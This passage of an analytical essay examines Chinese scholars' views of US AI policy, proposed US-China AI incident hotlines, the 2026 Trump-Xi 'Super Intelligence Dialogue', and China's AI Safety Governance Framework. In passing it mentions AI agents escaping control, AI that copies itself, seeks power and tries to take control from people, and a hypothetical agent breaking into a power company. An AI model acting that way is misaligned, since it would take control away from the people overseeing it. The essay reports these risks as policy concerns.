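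The argument for helping developing countries is partly about reaching them before the United States does. Cai and Wang describe an American program to export complete AI systems, from chips and data centers to models, and a planned "Tech Corps" of experts who would teach developing countries to use them. They worry that a country that builds on American technology cannot easily change supplier and loses its say over standards. They advise Beijing to keep developing its own technology, take a leading part in global rules, and work more closely with developing countries. A government that builds on Chinese data centers could become dependent in the same way. Cai Cuihong acknowledges this in the interview, saying that the aim should not be to replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

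Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gives the most flattering account of the policy in China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026). Xiao contrasts a vision of AI as a strategic asset for governments to guard with export controls and alliances with one of AI as a public good. Xiao credits China with the second, citing the new World AI Cooperation Organization and a promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries, both announced in Shanghai in July 2026. Xiao doesn't mention that a country behind in chips also benefits if AI is a public good.

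None of these writers treats American safety warnings as a pretext. In the interview, Cai Cuihong describes Anthropic as giving more weight than other companies to the safety of advanced models and also wanting strict chip controls, but does not suggest that the safety concern is a pretext for the controls.

### Suspicion without dishonesty

Cai Cuihong's *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* (2025) ("Beyond the Thucydides Trap?") helps explain why the charge is easy to believe. The American scholar Graham Allison uses the term "Thucydides Trap" for a pattern in which an established power's fear of a rising one leads to war. Cai argues that AI makes this pattern more likely in some ways and less likely in others, and calls the result "symbiotic rivalry".

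Cai Cuihong writes that when one country restricts a technology to guard against a risk, its rival sees an attempt to gain an advantage and responds. The United States tightens export controls, China speeds up its own research, and Chinese progress makes Americans more anxious. The same thing happened with nuclear weapons, but governments could at least count each other's launchers by satellite. Neither government can tell from outside what the other's AI models could do in a war, so each tends to assume the worst. Something close to the pretext charge can therefore arise even if nobody has lied.

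Safety work in the narrow sense is an exception, because if one country makes its models easier to control and tests them more thoroughly for dangerous behavior, the other has less to fear. Amodei asks for both testing in American laboratories, which would make China safer too, and a chip ban, which would worsen the cycle of suspicion.

Cai Cuihong is less convincing on economics. Cai argues that shared supply chains make a real break between the United States and China too costly, but three US administrations have added restrictions and accepted the cost each time.

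### What the Tsinghua scholars propose

Xiao and colleagues published their collection on AI in the two countries in June 2026, soon after the governments agreed to hold talks. Their center at Tsinghua has held 14 rounds of unofficial discussions on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019.

Xiao complains in the collection that the idea of winning the AI race now dominates American policy. Xiao mainly fears that as AI systems act more independently, governments will find it harder to tell an accident from an attack. An AI agent that broke into a Chinese power company because of a fault in its training might look exactly like an American operation. Xiao thinks experts on both sides have very similar worries about where AI is going, whatever their politics.

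Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to build on a November 2024 agreement in which Xi and President Biden said that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun wants Britain, France and Russia to join, and suggests extending the principle to the most destructive conventional weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The civilian dangers he lists include AI agents that escape control and terrorists who use AI. He hopes that work on these dangers will lead the two countries to see that they share a risk as well as compete.

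The most practical proposal, from Qi Haotian of Peking University, is a hotline limited to establishing whether a dangerous AI incident is real, how far it extends and whether it is still spreading. The two sides would agree in advance on a short form giving the time of the incident, the sectors affected, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain it. They would not argue about blame during the incident. Dong Ting, another Tsinghua contributor, makes a similar case for a hotline to deal with faked videos. Dong recalls that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because one letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis had taken nearly 12 hours to receive and decode.

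A hotline can work even if neither government thinks the other is sincere. Each gives up only a little information and can stop using the line if the other abuses it. An agreement to slow AI development requires much more trust, because a country that complies could fall behind one that cheats. The pretext charge should therefore do more damage to a slowdown agreement than to the measures these scholars want first.

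### Lu's two paths to AGI

In an essay on AGI in the same collection, Lu Chuanying calls the American approach a "model-centered path" (模型中心道路). He says the United States treats AGI as the final goal of technical progress, puts its money and chips into making models more capable, and relies on a few large companies to do it, while the government plans, funds basic research and regulates safety. Lu thinks this approach can produce quick breakthroughs, but that it commits most of the resources to one technical route, so the country will find it hard to change course if that route stops working.

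Lu writes that China is on a "general infrastructure path" (通用基础设施道路) and that its strategy documents do not explicitly adopt the concept of AGI. The state builds computing networks, organizes data and opens factories and public services to AI trials, and Lu expects general capability to build up from this use. He considers the Chinese path steadier and easier to control, but admits that coordination takes substantial resources and that nobody knows how fast breakthroughs will come. He does not say which path is better.

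Lu's contrast is mostly consistent with Chan's testimony to Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. But Lu describes the Chinese approach as a way to reach AGI, so an American commissioner looking for proof that China is racing to build it could quote him. He also makes American policy look more single-minded than it was. He dates systematic planning for AGI to a 2016 report from the Obama White House. Cai and Wang describe the same report as a study of opportunities and risks by an administration that treated AI like other important technologies. The report concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little influence on policy at the time.

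If Lu is right about the two paths, a limit on training the largest models would constrain American companies more than Chinese ones. Beijing would then have a good reason to welcome such a limit, as long as it did not come with chip controls, because putting AI in every factory requires chips as much as training a single enormous model does.

### The government talks of 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and had not held a second round two years later. The Commission's proposal came out during this gap but probably did not cause it, because six months had already passed without another meeting, and a new American president took office two months after the proposal appeared. Sun notes that after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, both governments said they would continue to cooperate on AI.

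In October 2025, Lu and Cai Yue thought government-level cooperation would be extremely hard under Trump. They were too pessimistic, at least about talks. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments.

Trump and Xi met again at the White House on September 24. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the meeting launched the AI dialogue but left disputes over Taiwan and technology competition unresolved. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety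 channel* (2026). Since the term now covers the whole technology, the dialogue's name does not mean the talks will be about AI smarter than people.

The summit also extended a tariff truce, and China promised to buy American coal. *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026) reports that some analysts thought the AI channel might matter more than either. But the channel produced little that could be enforced. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". The two sides agreed to discuss how to notify each other of AI incidents. This is close to what Qi and Cai Cuihong had recommended that summer, though there is no evidence that either of them influenced the agreement.

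The summit was a fair test of whether the charge blocks cooperation, because Global Times had accused Amodei of hiding a plan to contain China only 11 days earlier. The foreign ministry had also complained of fearmongering. Beijing could have cited these complaints to refuse talks about AI safety, but Xi went to Washington and publicly called for AI to remain "under human control".

It is not publicly known whether Chinese officials questioned American motives in private. They may well have, since a government can object to export controls and discuss accidents at the same meeting. Suspicion may also have kept the agreement small, but the American position is a simpler explanation. Mills reports that Trump wanted to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", so China had no partner for a binding limit even if it had wanted one.

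It is unclear whether the dialogue met by its deadline. The AI incident hotline that Amodei credited to the White House in November suggests that the idea of notification had advanced. No one has yet tested the charge against a harder proposal, such as allowing American and Chinese inspectors into each other's data centers.

### China's own attention to AI risk

In September 2026, the same month as the Global Times editorial, China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version came out in September 2024, two months before the Commission's report. Its list of risks already included AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from people. Chinese specialists had put a fear much like Amodei's into an official document two years before his essay on slowing down.

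The framework began as guidance, without penalties for companies that ignored it, so it is better evidence of what Chinese specialists worry about than of how Chinese laboratories behave. Xi has raised the same concern in his speeches. At the Shanghai conference in July, he said that China was improving its laws and ethical rules to make AI "safe, secure and controllable", in a passage that Xiao quotes in China Daily. An American skeptic could reply that the Communist Party wants everything in China to be controllable, including AI. That is probably most of the explanation for chatbots that answer political questions, but it does not explain a warning about AI that copies itself.

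The Chinese security services are worried about AI too. The state security minister's call for faster work on preventing AI risks, which the Associated Press reported in September, was probably about foreign hackers at least as much as AI that escapes control. But a system for managing either risk would need some of the measures Amodei asks of American companies, such as tests before release and prompt reports of accidents. Beijing can build such a system without accepting any of his claims about China.
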